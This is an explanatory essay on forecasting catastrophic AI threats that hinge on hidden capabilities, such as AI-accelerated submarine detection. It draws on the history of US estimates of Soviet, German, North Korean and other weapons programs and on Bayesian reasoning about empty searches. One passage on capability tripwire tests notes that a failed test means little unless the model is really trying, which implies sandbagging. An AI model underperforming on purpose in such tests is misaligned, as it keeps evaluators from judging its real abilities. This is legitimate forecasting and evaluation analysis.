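# Forecasting AI threats that depend on undisclosed or classified capabilities

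## Why some AI threats cannot be estimated from public evidence

Forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) usually describe a threat pathway, a series of steps that would all have to happen for AI to cause a given disaster. For most steps, forecasters can draw on published research, test results and history. But some pathways require a particular technology, called an enabling technology, and outsiders may be unable to check whether it exists. Government analysts have long had the same problem with foreign weapons. Their written judgments about things they cannot observe directly are called intelligence estimates. Much of what is known about forecasting when someone is hiding the decisive fact comes from the record of past estimates.

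### A pathway that turns on one technology

The United States, Russia and China keep some of their nuclear weapons on submarines that hide at sea, so that an enemy who destroyed every missile on land would still face retaliation. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a hypothetical world in which, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, bringing a century of progress in a decade. Before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had sailed on its first deployment, sensing science would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be at the end of that submarine's service life. The paper presents this as an illustration and does not predict dates.

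The chain of events leading to catastrophe runs roughly as follows. AI speeds up research on sensors, which yields a way to find and follow submarines. Some state then deploys it widely enough to track most of an enemy's missile submarines at once. In a crisis, that state strikes first, or its enemy does for fear of losing its submarines.

The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely the tracking technology is to become available. The probability of the whole route is the probability that the technology becomes available, multiplied by the probability of the later steps if it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the later steps have a 2 percent chance once the technology exists. A forecaster who thinks the technology is 90 percent likely arrives at 1.8 percent for the route, while one who thinks it is 1 percent likely arrives at 0.02 percent. Research on how leaders behave in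 a crisis cannot resolve this ninetyfold difference, because it informs only the estimate for the later steps.

Specialists who work from open sources disagree about whether future technology will make missile submarines easy to find. An article from City St George's, a university in London, describes quantum magnetometers, which measure tiny disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and could in theory detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study, that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* and reached nearly the opposite view. Sanchez found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, improved detection, and only incrementally,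 and judged it "highly unlikely" that a threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades.

Sanchez's study is direct evidence about the technologies that feature in the public debate. A sensor that some navy has developed in secret, on a principle missing from that debate, falls outside it. The enabling technology may therefore be in any of three states:

- It exists already, in a secret program, meaning work whose existence or results a government or company keeps from the public. The step is then complete, and the danger is present whether or not AI speeds up research.
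- It is possible but nobody has built it. The pace of research then decides when it arrives, and a tenfold speed-up matters a great deal.
- It is impossible, and no amount of research will complete the chain.

A reader of the open literature sees no working system in any of these cases.

### Where public silence comes from

Public silence about a technology is evidence against its existence only to the extent that people would have disclosed it if it existed. That depends on who is silent and why.

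A state that classifies its work on submarine detection tends to classify its successes, its failures and any decision not to try, so public silence barely favours one of these explanations over another. A discovery can also stay classified for years after it stops being new. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a summary of the OpenAI paper, repeats its example of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which discovered public-key cryptography years before academics published it and kept the discovery classified. The example also shows a limit to state secrecy, since anyone can rediscover a principle of mathematics or physics. If many capable people have worked openly on a problem for a long time and found nothing, their failure is better evidence than the state's silence that the state has not solved it either.

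Classification also hides secrets from some groups better than from others. According to AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Public ignorance of a program is therefore weak evidence that a rival government doesn't know about it.

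Companies usually want to sell what they have, so if one had gained a valuable ability three years ago, customers would probably be using it by now. Outsiders should expect to have heard nothing about an ability gained last month. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that three to nine months typically pass between when a leading AI ability first exists and when it is announced, but it did not base this on a count of cases. The group expected a company to stay quiet for longer about artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, because the company's leaders would fear public backlash, rivals speeding up and a forced shutdown. If that is right, the usual delay is least informative about the most important abilities, because companies have more reason to hide them.

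The public record becomes more lopsided when researchers publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones. The literature would then contain no alarming results even if researchers had found some. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the AI company Anthropic was withholding some details of the software flaws that its Mythos model had found, while giving examples of others. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) publicly described two attacks that affected no system in use. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet but withheld their methods. Outsiders can learn from such an announcement that a weakness exists, but they cannot judge how serious it is.

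The three sources of nondisclosure can overlap, as they did in December, when the companies consulted the US government about what to disclose and when.

### Terms for error and evidence

When public evidence is missing, an analyst can err in two directions. A miss denies or understates a capability that exists, as when analysts assure a navy that nobody can track its submarines while a rival is tracking them. A false alarm asserts a capability that does not exist or overstates one that does, as when analysts credit the rival with a tracking network that never worked. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, describes this as an unavoidable trade-off in sonar. An operator who treats every faint sound as a submarine will miss few submarines but chase many whales and fishing boats. Similarly, an analyst who treats every odd purchase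 as a weapons program will miss few programs but raise many false alarms.

Much of the evidence that reaches analysts concerns dual-use technology, which can serve both peaceful and military purposes or, in a looser military sense, both defence and attack. Seabed sensors off a country's coast may monitor earthquakes or listen for submarines, so analysts cannot infer the country's intentions from their presence alone. Stefanick points out that the technologies a navy would use to hunt an enemy's missile submarines also protect its own.

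When analysts don't know what another country or organisation intends, they often assume it will act as their own would, a habit called mirror imaging. American missile submarines patrol the open Atlantic and Pacific largely on their own, while China and Russia keep theirs in defended waters near home. An American analyst who expected Chinese submarines to patrol as American ones do would look in the wrong seas. Mirror imaging can also lead analysts to miss a whole program, for instance if they assume that a government will keep a treaty because their own would. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons program after signing the convention that banned such weapons.

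A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If navies had announced ten revolutions in submarine detection and one had come true, the base rate would be one in ten. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* observes that people have always feared transparent oceans and that technological constraints have so far kept those fears from coming true. This history supports starting from a low probability, but less strongly than it appears to, because it comes from the public record. If a navy had secretly succeeded, the public record would still show a fear that had not come true.

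Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about twenty of them turn out to be true. Checking this requires finding out which claims were true, which may take decades or never happen when the claims concern secrets.

### How far an empty search lowers the odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

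odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If a capability would be totally classified, public silence is almost as likely when it exists as when it doesn't, so the ratio is close to 1 and the silence barely changes the odds.

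Every number in this example is invented. An analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a certain country has a secret program to track submarines. The odds that the program exists are therefore 0.20 divided by 0.80, or 0.25. Investigators search for the program and find nothing. The example assumes for now that if no program exists, the search is certain to find nothing.

If such searches find 30 percent of real programs, they miss 70 percent. The likelihood ratio of an empty search is therefore 0.70 divided by 1, or 0.7, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.175. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.175/1.175, or about 15 percent. The analyst's estimate has fallen from 20 percent to 15, which would hardly change anyone's plans.

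If the searches find 90 percent of real programs, the ratio is 0.1 and the odds fall to 0.025, a probability of about 2.4 percent. The same empty search result would then nearly rule out a program in the country. The table also includes a second analyst, who started with a probability of 50 percent.

| Invented example | Searches find 30% of real programs | Searches find 90% of real programs |
|---|---|---|
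| Likelihood ratio of finding nothing | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Belief after the search, starting from 20% | 15% | 2.4% |
| Belief after the search, starting from 50% | 41% | 9% |

Even after the good search, one analyst's estimate is almost four times the other's, so their starting estimates also matter. Evidence of motive can inform those. Horowitz (2026), for example, told a US commission that China is expanding its undersea military power to undermine American superiority under the sea. An analyst who accepts this has reason to start with a higher estimate for a Chinese program than for one in a country without that aim, although motive is not evidence that the technology works.

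False positives change these results little. If investigators wrongly report a program in 10 percent of the cases where none exists, finding nothing is slightly weaker evidence that there is no program, and the first analyst's final estimates rise from 15 to 16 percent and from 2.4 to 2.7 percent.

Three independent searches that each find 30 percent of programs have a combined ratio of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34, which would lower the first analyst's estimate to about 8 percent. But searches for secret programs are seldom independent. If the program is underground and all three searches rely on satellite photographs, the second and third would miss it for the same reason as the first, so they should change the estimate very little.

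The detection rate is the hardest number to estimate. Investigators can count only the programs they found and, sometimes, those that defectors or opened archives revealed later. Because this count leaves out programs that never came to light, a rate calculated from it will tend to be too high, and a search that finds nothing will look more reassuring than it is.

An AI model's hidden abilities are easier to estimate when testers have access to the model. Karnofsky (2024) pointed out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that testers can choose a task that any dangerous model would have to manage first, such as answering questions about biological weapons. A model that fails is probably far from being able to guide an amateur through making such a weapon. Nearly every dangerous model would pass, so a failure has a likelihood ratio close to zero, provided the model is really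 trying. Once models pass, easy tests give neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger, so testers need tasks about as hard as the feared act itself, which are slow and expensive to run.

### Why impossibility is a separate question

The example so far had two possibilities, a program or no program. If there is no program, the technology may be possible but unbuilt, or it may be impossible, and a search for programs cannot distinguish between these two cases. An analyst might start, again with invented numbers, at 20 percent for a working technology in a secret program, 50 percent for possible but unbuilt, and 30 percent for impossible. If a search that would find 90 percent of real programs finds nothing, the three figures become roughly 2, 61 and 37 percent.

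The probability that the technology is impossible has risen by seven points, but only because a secret program now seems less likely. The ratio of unbuilt to impossible remains five to three, because the search was certain to find nothing in either case. Even a perfect search that found nothing would leave the probability of impossibility at 37.5 percent, and further searches would not change that. This is a serious gap for a forecaster looking ten or twenty years ahead, since a technology that is merely unbuilt could still be built in that time.

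Only a working device would prove that an undisclosed technology is possible. Finding a program to develop it is not enough, because governments can pay for research that never works.

Other evidence does bear on what is possible, and much of it is public. Physics, for example, can set limits that apply to anyone building a sensor. At a distance, a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the range, so a magnetometer a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far, and less if natural magnetic noise hides the signal. The search area is also vast. According to Stefanick, American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. A sensor with a reach of 30 kilometres covers about 2,800 square kilometres, so watching 20 million at once would take about 7,000 sensors, even with no overlap.

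Stefanick makes a general argument of this kind. He holds that any new sensor or algorithm will have to pick submarines out of background noise, deliberate jamming and decoys, and that there are fundamental limits on what computers can extract from such data. This argument applies to secret sensors as well, which a survey of known devices cannot cover. It does not prove that detection is impossible, because it rests partly on cost and on how defenders will respond, and Stefanick himself concludes only that the submarines are likely to remain reliable for twenty years and beyond. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) similarly qualifies its claim, saying that the laws of physics keep the seas far from transparent "for now".

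Mathematical evidence can be more conclusive. A proof that no method of a certain kind exists applies to secret programs as well as public ones. A valid attack on a cipher shows that the cipher was always breakable, and the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported existed before any person or model found them. If neither a proof nor an attack is public, it remains an open question whether the cipher can be broken, no matter how long it has gone without a known break.

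It is easier to show by experiment that a capability is possible than that it is impossible. If a sensor follows a quiet submarine across an ocean, then such tracking is possible. A failed test shows only that this design didn't work under these conditions, unless physicists can explain the failure by a limit that would apply to every other design. In that case, the failure is evidence that tracking is impossible.

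## Estimates of foreign nuclear weapons programs

The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 proved that an atomic bomb was possible. After the war, American analysts had to estimate when the Soviet Union, working in secret, would build one. This was easier than forecasting a new submarine detector because the bomb already existed elsewhere, but their estimates were still wrong by years.

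### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Office of Reports and Estimates, an early branch of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was responsible for predicting that date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), an article from the agency's history staff, traces the office's forecasts over the three years before the test.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
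|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | None given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The last of these estimates was issued five days before the test. Its most probable date for a bomb was almost four years too late, and its earliest date was about ten months too late. The 1946 forecast had allowed for a bomb in early 1950, but revisions over the next three years put more weight on 1953, making the projections, in Steury's words, "more precise but less accurate". The drafters of 1946 had warned that any such projection was "at best educated guesswork", but it remained in use until the test. British analysts, who also reasoned mainly from the supply of uranium, forecast a bomb by January 1951.

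Some senior officials expected the Soviets to take much longer to build an atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never succeed, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Groves had consulted American industrialists, including an official of the chemical company DuPont, who told him in May 1945 that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things", meaning a plant like the one that made American plutonium. At a committee meeting on 1 June, the vice president of Union Carbide said the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium plant like the one his company ran.

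Two other witnesses at that meeting gave much shorter estimates. DuPont's president said the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plutonium plant, assuming they had the basic plans. The president of Westinghouse said they would need at least three years to get another type of uranium plant working, if they could use captured German scientists. The Soviet test came four years and three months later, after espionage and recruitment had partly met both conditions. But Groves was more confident in his long estimate after hearing the testimony. In 1948 he told magazine readers that the Soviets would need at least a decade even if the United States had sent them complete blueprints.

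### Why the forecasts were late

The analysts based their estimate on the pace of the American project. In June 1947 they judged that the Soviets had, at best, a small pilot reactor like the one American scientists had first run in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from that reactor to their first bomb test, in July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit". The Soviets tested their first bomb four months before that date.

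Steury lists several Soviet advantages that the American timetable left out. The US government had published an official account of its project in 1945, Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and German scientists were working in the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders also knew for certain that a bomb could be made, while the first country to build one had to spend time finding out. They could therefore commit resources without fearing that the effort was futile. The analysts had considered espionage and dismissed it, and as late as July 1950, almost a year after the first Soviet test, the CIA still believed that the Soviets had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project. Houghton describes Groves's version of the error as a classic case of mirror imaging.

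The analysts thought that a shortage of uranium cancelled out any such help. The United States had a near-monopoly of ore containing 50 percent uranium or more, while the Soviets often had to work with ore containing 1 or 2 percent. Britain and the United States had also bought up foreign sources and restricted exports of equipment. Prewar geological surveys seemed to set a firm limit on Soviet production. But by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

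American intelligence analysts had indirect evidence of the Soviet nuclear program. An engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of distilled calcium, which was pure enough to help extract uranium from its ore. American factories made 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed rail cars of it leaving for the Soviet plant where a captured German team was producing uranium, and CIA tests later that year confirmed that the calcium was suitable. Steury writes that non-nuclear uses could not have consumed so much calcium of that purity. The shipments were therefore far more likely if the Soviet Union had a large uranium program than if it did not.

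The June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the program was going badly because known Soviet ore could not supply them. The analysts could instead have taken the calcium as evidence that the ore estimate was too low, since a government is unlikely to import a hundred times the American output of a purifying agent without material to purify. New information did lead the CIA to raise its estimate of Soviet uranium reserves in the summer of 1948, but the forecast dates did not change.

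Steury suggests that the analysts, mostly physicists and engineers, were uncomfortable with reports from spies and trusted what looked like hard data. One CIA scientist of the period blamed hubris. The subject also got little attention. None of the about 80 estimates that the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 dealt solely with the Soviet bomb.

### The German program

Groves had also run the wartime effort, from September 1943, to find out whether Germany was building a bomb. American scientists had feared that Germany was ahead. The effort culminated in the Alsos mission, whose teams of scientists and soldiers followed the invading armies and seized German laboratories, papers and physicists. In November 1944 they found documents in Strasbourg that convinced them Germany would not get a bomb. They were right, as German work was still at the stage of basic research in the spring of 1945.

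Vince Houghton's book *The Nuclear Spies* (2019) attributes the difference between the two cases to organisation. Groves ran a centralised effort against Germany, whereas after the war the work was scattered among weak agencies that fought each other. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues praise the book's history but reject this explanation.

McDonnell, one of the reviewers, objects that Groves's teams became confident only when an invasion gave them access to German scientists and laboratories. They had no prospect of the same access in the Soviet Union. McDonnell's explanation fits the timing better than Houghton's, because the centralised effort had existed for more than a year before the Strasbourg documents changed its conclusion.

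In that year Groves's group had continued to suspect a serious German bomb program that did not exist. Rovner, another reviewer, describes how the group explained away the evidence against one. German physicists were openly publishing on topics that the United States censored, which the Americans took for a ruse. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no sign of a bomb project, but the Americans gave this little weight because they couldn't access the source directly. Groves's group existed only because Germany might be building a bomb, so Rovner suspects that agencies with broader duties sensed the truth months earlier. Rovner also defends the group's suspicion. The Allies were already committed to destroying the Nazi regime, so a false alarm would do little harm, while missing a real program could have been catastrophic.

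Centralisation would have helped in the Soviet case only if some part of the government had a better estimate that it did not pass on. Rovner finds no sign of one, and concludes that a stronger intelligence chief would only have reinforced the wrong view. Several scientists and diplomats outside the intelligence agencies had made a better forecast, saying in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Houghton accepts that officials ignored them, and says the scientists had alienated those in power by campaigning for international control of atomic energy. Gallagher, a third reviewer, argues that Groves and his allies deliberately shut them out because their forecast undermined the case for relying on an American monopoly.

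Groves's errors matched his opinion of each country. He overestimated the German program, whose scientists he admired, and underestimated the Soviet program, which depended on industry he did not admire.

After 1949, American analysts went from underestimating the Soviet nuclear program to overestimating it. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* records that in August 1950 the CIA credited the Soviets with 25 available bombs, when they had no stockpile of ready weapons. A December 1957 estimate allowed for up to 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had four that year. Analysts had come to treat the worst plausible case as the prudent one because they believed an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead to more military preparation than necessary. However, they again underestimated Soviet uranium production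 in the mid-1950s.

### What larger counts find

Alex Bollfrass compared American, British, West German and East German estimates of foreign nuclear programs during the Cold War, and summarised the results for the political science site Good Authority. American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while half of the West and East German estimates were wrong. From the 1960s on, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates.

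Bollfrass compared what each agency wrote at the time with what historians now believe. *Desert Mystery*, a Wilson Center article from the same research, does this for Israel. American agencies recognised the nuclear complex at Dimona only in late 1960, more than five years after Israel had secretly committed itself to a nuclear program. British analysts wrote in 1961 that Dimona's purpose was probably partly military. West German intelligence still said in 1985 that it had no proof of Israeli weapons, while East German military intelligence stated in 1988 that Israel had exactly 20 warheads. Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so the historical consensus Bollfrass used to judge these estimates could be wrong in its details.

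*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It concluded that the United States had overestimated programs much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for reasons related to policy. According to *Weapons grade*, Koch's magazine profile of Montgomery, nine of the 16 were overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery observed that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous in the early 2000s, just as relations between the two governments worsened.

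Much of the gap in accuracy can come from what each study counts. In a hypothetical example, analysts report on 20 countries once a year for ten years. Sixteen have no weapons program, and the analysts say so every time, which makes 160 correct reports. The other four have programs throughout, which the analysts miss for the first five years and then report correctly, adding 20 wrong reports and 20 correct ones. The analysts are right in 180 of 200 reports, or 90 percent, but a study that counts programs would show that they got all four wrong at some point.

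Bollfrass counted individual estimates, while Montgomery and Mount reached one verdict per state. Someone who knows only the famous failures will rate the analysts lower than either study does. Bollfrass points out that legislative inquiries and news investigations expose failures and seldom examine routine work that turned out to be correct.

This does not explain why the two studies disagree about the direction of error. A study limited to states that probably sought a bomb leaves out most of the countries where analysts could infer a program that did not exist, so it should find fewer overestimates. The studies may have measured different things. If a country never gets a bomb, every forecast that it soon would was an overestimate, even if analysts also missed half of its equipment. Libya may be such a case. Montgomery counts it as overestimated, while Bollfrass notes that the full extent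 of Libya's purchases became known only in 2004, through intelligence on the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

The verdict on an estimate can also depend on when a researcher gives it. In mid-2010 Montgomery doubted the American claim that North Korea had a developed program to enrich uranium. That November, North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a complete enrichment plant. The plant makes North Korea a much weaker example of overestimation, although it does not prove that the warnings of 2002 were accurate at the time.

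### Judgments about intentions

In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined American judgments from 1957 to 1966 about whether other countries wanted nuclear weapons or would seek them, and found that close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. According to the paper's online appendix, a judgment was correct if it gave an event better than even odds and the event happened within the stated period, usually ten years, or if it gave worse than even odds and the event did not happen. Miller scored 199 judgments this way and left out another 54 because words like "could" and "might" made them impossible to score.

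The percentages in the appendix work out to the following numbers of errors.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgments | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| False alarms | 18 | 8 |
| Misses | 4 | 13 |

In the 1950s, the typical error was to expect a bomb from a country that never built one. The declassified 1957 estimate gave Japan an even chance of building a bomb and described Sweden as likely to build one (National Security Archive, 2005). It was also written without knowledge that France had already made the basic decisions to build a bomb. Such estimates can be hard to score because a country may pursue a weapon without building one, as Sweden did when its military ran a covert weapons research program.

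By the 1960s misses outnumbered false alarms 13 to 8. Bollfrass also reports more misses than false alarms for the period since then, but at a much higher ratio of ten to one. The judgments are also not fully independent. West Germany and Japan account for 20 each, so one mistaken belief about either country could produce several errors.

Calibration also improved. In 1957 and 1958 the analysts made 14 judgments that Miller coded as certain, and only six of the predicted events happened. From 1960 to 1966 they were right in 29 of 31 such judgments. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Forecasts had improved most for the European allies and Japan, which were not the main targets of the first American photographic satellites, introduced in 1959, so the satellites seem a less likely explanation. A similar estimate from 1974 scored 89 percent, so the improvement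 was not limited to the 1960s.

### North Korea and Pakistan

In early 2017, American intelligence agencies told the new Trump administration that North Korea was at least four years away from a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. One official recalled estimates of 2020 or even 2022, according to WRAL's *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea’s Nuclear Strides*, a New York Times story from January 2018. North Korea successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017. In September it exploded what was probably a hydrogen bomb, which officials had also believed to be years away, and in November it tested a missile with the range to reach the whole United States.

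Intelligence officials admitted to two wrong assumptions. They had expected North Korea to need about as long to master the rocketry as other countries had during the Cold War, which underestimated its access to computer modelling and foreign expertise. They had also underestimated the priority that Kim Jong Un gave to the program. The first error is close to the mistake of 1947, when analysts also applied the time that earlier builders had needed to a country that could borrow from them. Analysts had also watched one type of missile fail repeatedly in 2016 while a parallel program was developing another, apparently from an old Soviet engine.

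The office of the director of national intelligence rejected the charge of failure and said that North Korea's abilities fell within the range of recent projections. An official report from 2000 gave it some support, predicting that North Korea would "most likely" have a nuclear missile able to hit American cities by 2015, which was at least two years too early. Bollfrass credits the agencies with such long-range warnings and sees the surprise of 2017 as a failure to track progress from quarter to quarter. That distinction is fair, but a government deciding when to build missile defences also needs to know when the threat will arrive. Even the date of success was disputed, because Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought North Korea still needed at least two more years to perfect a weapon that could threaten American cities.

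Researchers disagree about how well intelligence agencies understood Pakistan's nuclear progress. Bollfrass says that American and British intelligence underestimated it despite watching Khan since he began importing equipment. Sokolski (2018), in *Improving the Role of Intelligence in Counterproliferation Policymaking*, says that American intelligence understood it well but policymakers were reluctant to act. For Sokolski's project, historians wrote case studies from open sources, and former officials who had taken part in the events then criticised the studies. Such officials know things that are not in the archives, but they may recall having more foresight than they did. Both accounts could be partly right if the analysts knew what Pakistan was building but expected it to take longer than it did.

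### Which programs were hardest to judge

Bollfrass found that larger and more complex programs attracted more errors, and that agencies were more likely to mischaracterise countries that produced nuclear energy. Collecting more information about these programs did not seem to make up for their complexity. A civilian nuclear industry is dual use, so it can conceal weapons work. In Miller's data, however, judgments about countries with power reactors were right slightly more often, though the difference could be due to chance. Miller studied judgments about intentions, so a large nuclear industry may make a program's progress harder to measure without making the government's intentions harder to judge.

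Estimates of programs that relied heavily on imports were also less accurate, which surprised Bollfrass, because shipments ought to be easier to track than work inside a closed country. The Soviet and North Korean cases suggest that this is because analysts based their timetables on what a country's own industry could do, which stops being a reliable guide to a program's speed when the country gets outside help. Help can also slow a program down. Montgomery, in Koch's profile, describes the parts sold secretly to aspiring nuclear states as worse than the average used car, and notes that Libya and Iraq failed despite plenty of assistance. Analysts can therefore learn from a shipment that a country is trying to build a weapon, but much less about when it will succeed.

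The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities to make sure that governments do not divert material to weapons. Intelligence estimates tended to be more accurate under stricter inspection rules. Bollfrass argues that inspectors help even when they only check the accounts of declared sites, because their presence makes secret work much harder to hide.

Formal public commitments were also informative, partly because analysts could infer which options a government wanted to keep from the restrictions it rejected. They did not simply believe a promise to stay non-nuclear. Informal statements were less dependable because governments bluff. Pakistan and North Korea made little secret of wanting the bomb, but in Bollfrass's account the United States still underestimated their ability to build it.

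### Where the base rate applies

These figures are most useful when a well-funded intelligence agency is judging whether a state is building a weapon that other states already have, as in the cases they came from. In such cases, forecasters have reason to trust the agency's broad judgment more than its dates. The Soviet and North Korean errors also give some reason to shorten any timetable based on the first country to succeed, because later builders know the weapon can be built and can buy, steal or read about part of the solution. Two striking cases are not enough to estimate how much shorter the timetable should be.

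Readers can easily mistake 90 percent accuracy for a detection rate. In the invented example with 20 countries, 90 percent of the analysts' reports were correct, but they detected only half of the real programs. A report of no program therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. An analyst who mistook 90 percent for the detection rate would use 0.1 and become far too confident that the country had no program. Programs that are never discovered also inflate the accuracy figure, because wrong reports of no program are counted as correct.

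The figures come from agencies with spies, satellites and intercepted messages, so a forecaster working from public sources cannot assume the same accuracy. Not every agency can assume it either, because the continental services did much worse than the American and British ones.

A bomb program needs ore, large plants and usually a test explosion, all of which other governments can detect. A secret method of breaking a cipher might need none of these, and a secret AI project would leave different traces. So an agency's success in finding reactors is weak evidence that it would find either.

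The nuclear record is least informative about technologies that nobody has shown to work. In every case after 1945, analysts knew that a bomb was possible, and their errors were about who would build one and when. Only the wartime estimate of Germany dates from before the first test, and the analysts who made it worked for a project that had committed itself to building a bomb. These counts therefore give a forecaster no base rate for whether an unproven technology, such as a new kind of submarine detector, is possible at all.

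## The Soviet biological weapons program

A biological weapons program leaves fewer visible traces than a nuclear program and can look much like ordinary medical research. The Soviet Union ran the largest such program in history. Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, almost eighteen years after Soviet leaders approved a major expansion.

### A treaty without inspections

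Soviet work on biological weapons dates from 1928. The United States started its own program during the Second World War and ended it in November 1969, when President Nixon renounced such weapons. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them worldwide. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to a US congressional committee, the Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. Countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

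American officials gave up inspections because they thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept them, according to Cross (2021). The American negotiator described the result as a "gentleman's agreement".

Soviet leaders had decided to break the Biological Weapons Convention before they signed it. Leitenberg dates their approval of a massive expansion of the weapons program to the end of 1971, about four months before the signing. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with friends in the leadership, who argued that the military should exploit the latest biotechnology. Soviet biologists had their own reasons to want military investment in the field. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes a science that had fallen far behind the West, and scientists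 who "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country.

In 1973 a secret decree created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medical and veterinary products as cover for weapons work. Davis (1999) writes in *Nuclear blindness* that genuine civilian work made up not much more than 15 percent of the activity at any Biopreparat site.

The organisation also hid its purpose from many of its own staff. Smithson, who interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, describes four levels of secrecy. Most recruits accepted what looked like ordinary research jobs. At the second level, managers told them that their results would help defend the country against an American weapons program. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the third level, and few knew everything their own institute did.

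### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Most of them fell ill in a neighbourhood downwind of a military biological facility.

That October, a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt published the first report in the West. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, use declassified documents to trace what followed. American analysts went back to satellite photographs and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks around the facility and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. They had held this evidence for months without seeing its importance.

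Soviet officials said that the victims had eaten meat from infected animals, which was possible because anthrax was endemic to the region. American analysts concluded that spores had escaped from the facility and that people had inhaled them. Autopsies could have shown which account was right, because inhaled and eaten anthrax damage different organs, but Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners.

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review its evidence. Meselson doubted the American explanation. Most of the agency's information was second-hand. Its analysts thought that some later victims had caught the disease from meat, yet there was no evidence of intestinal anthrax. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson called the Soviet explanation "completely plausible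 and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

The US government had also damaged its own credibility. In 1982 the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use against people in Southeast Asia. Meselson and other investigators later found the charge unsubstantiated. This probably made Meselson and others more doubtful of the same agencies' accusation about Sverdlovsk, where the violation was real.

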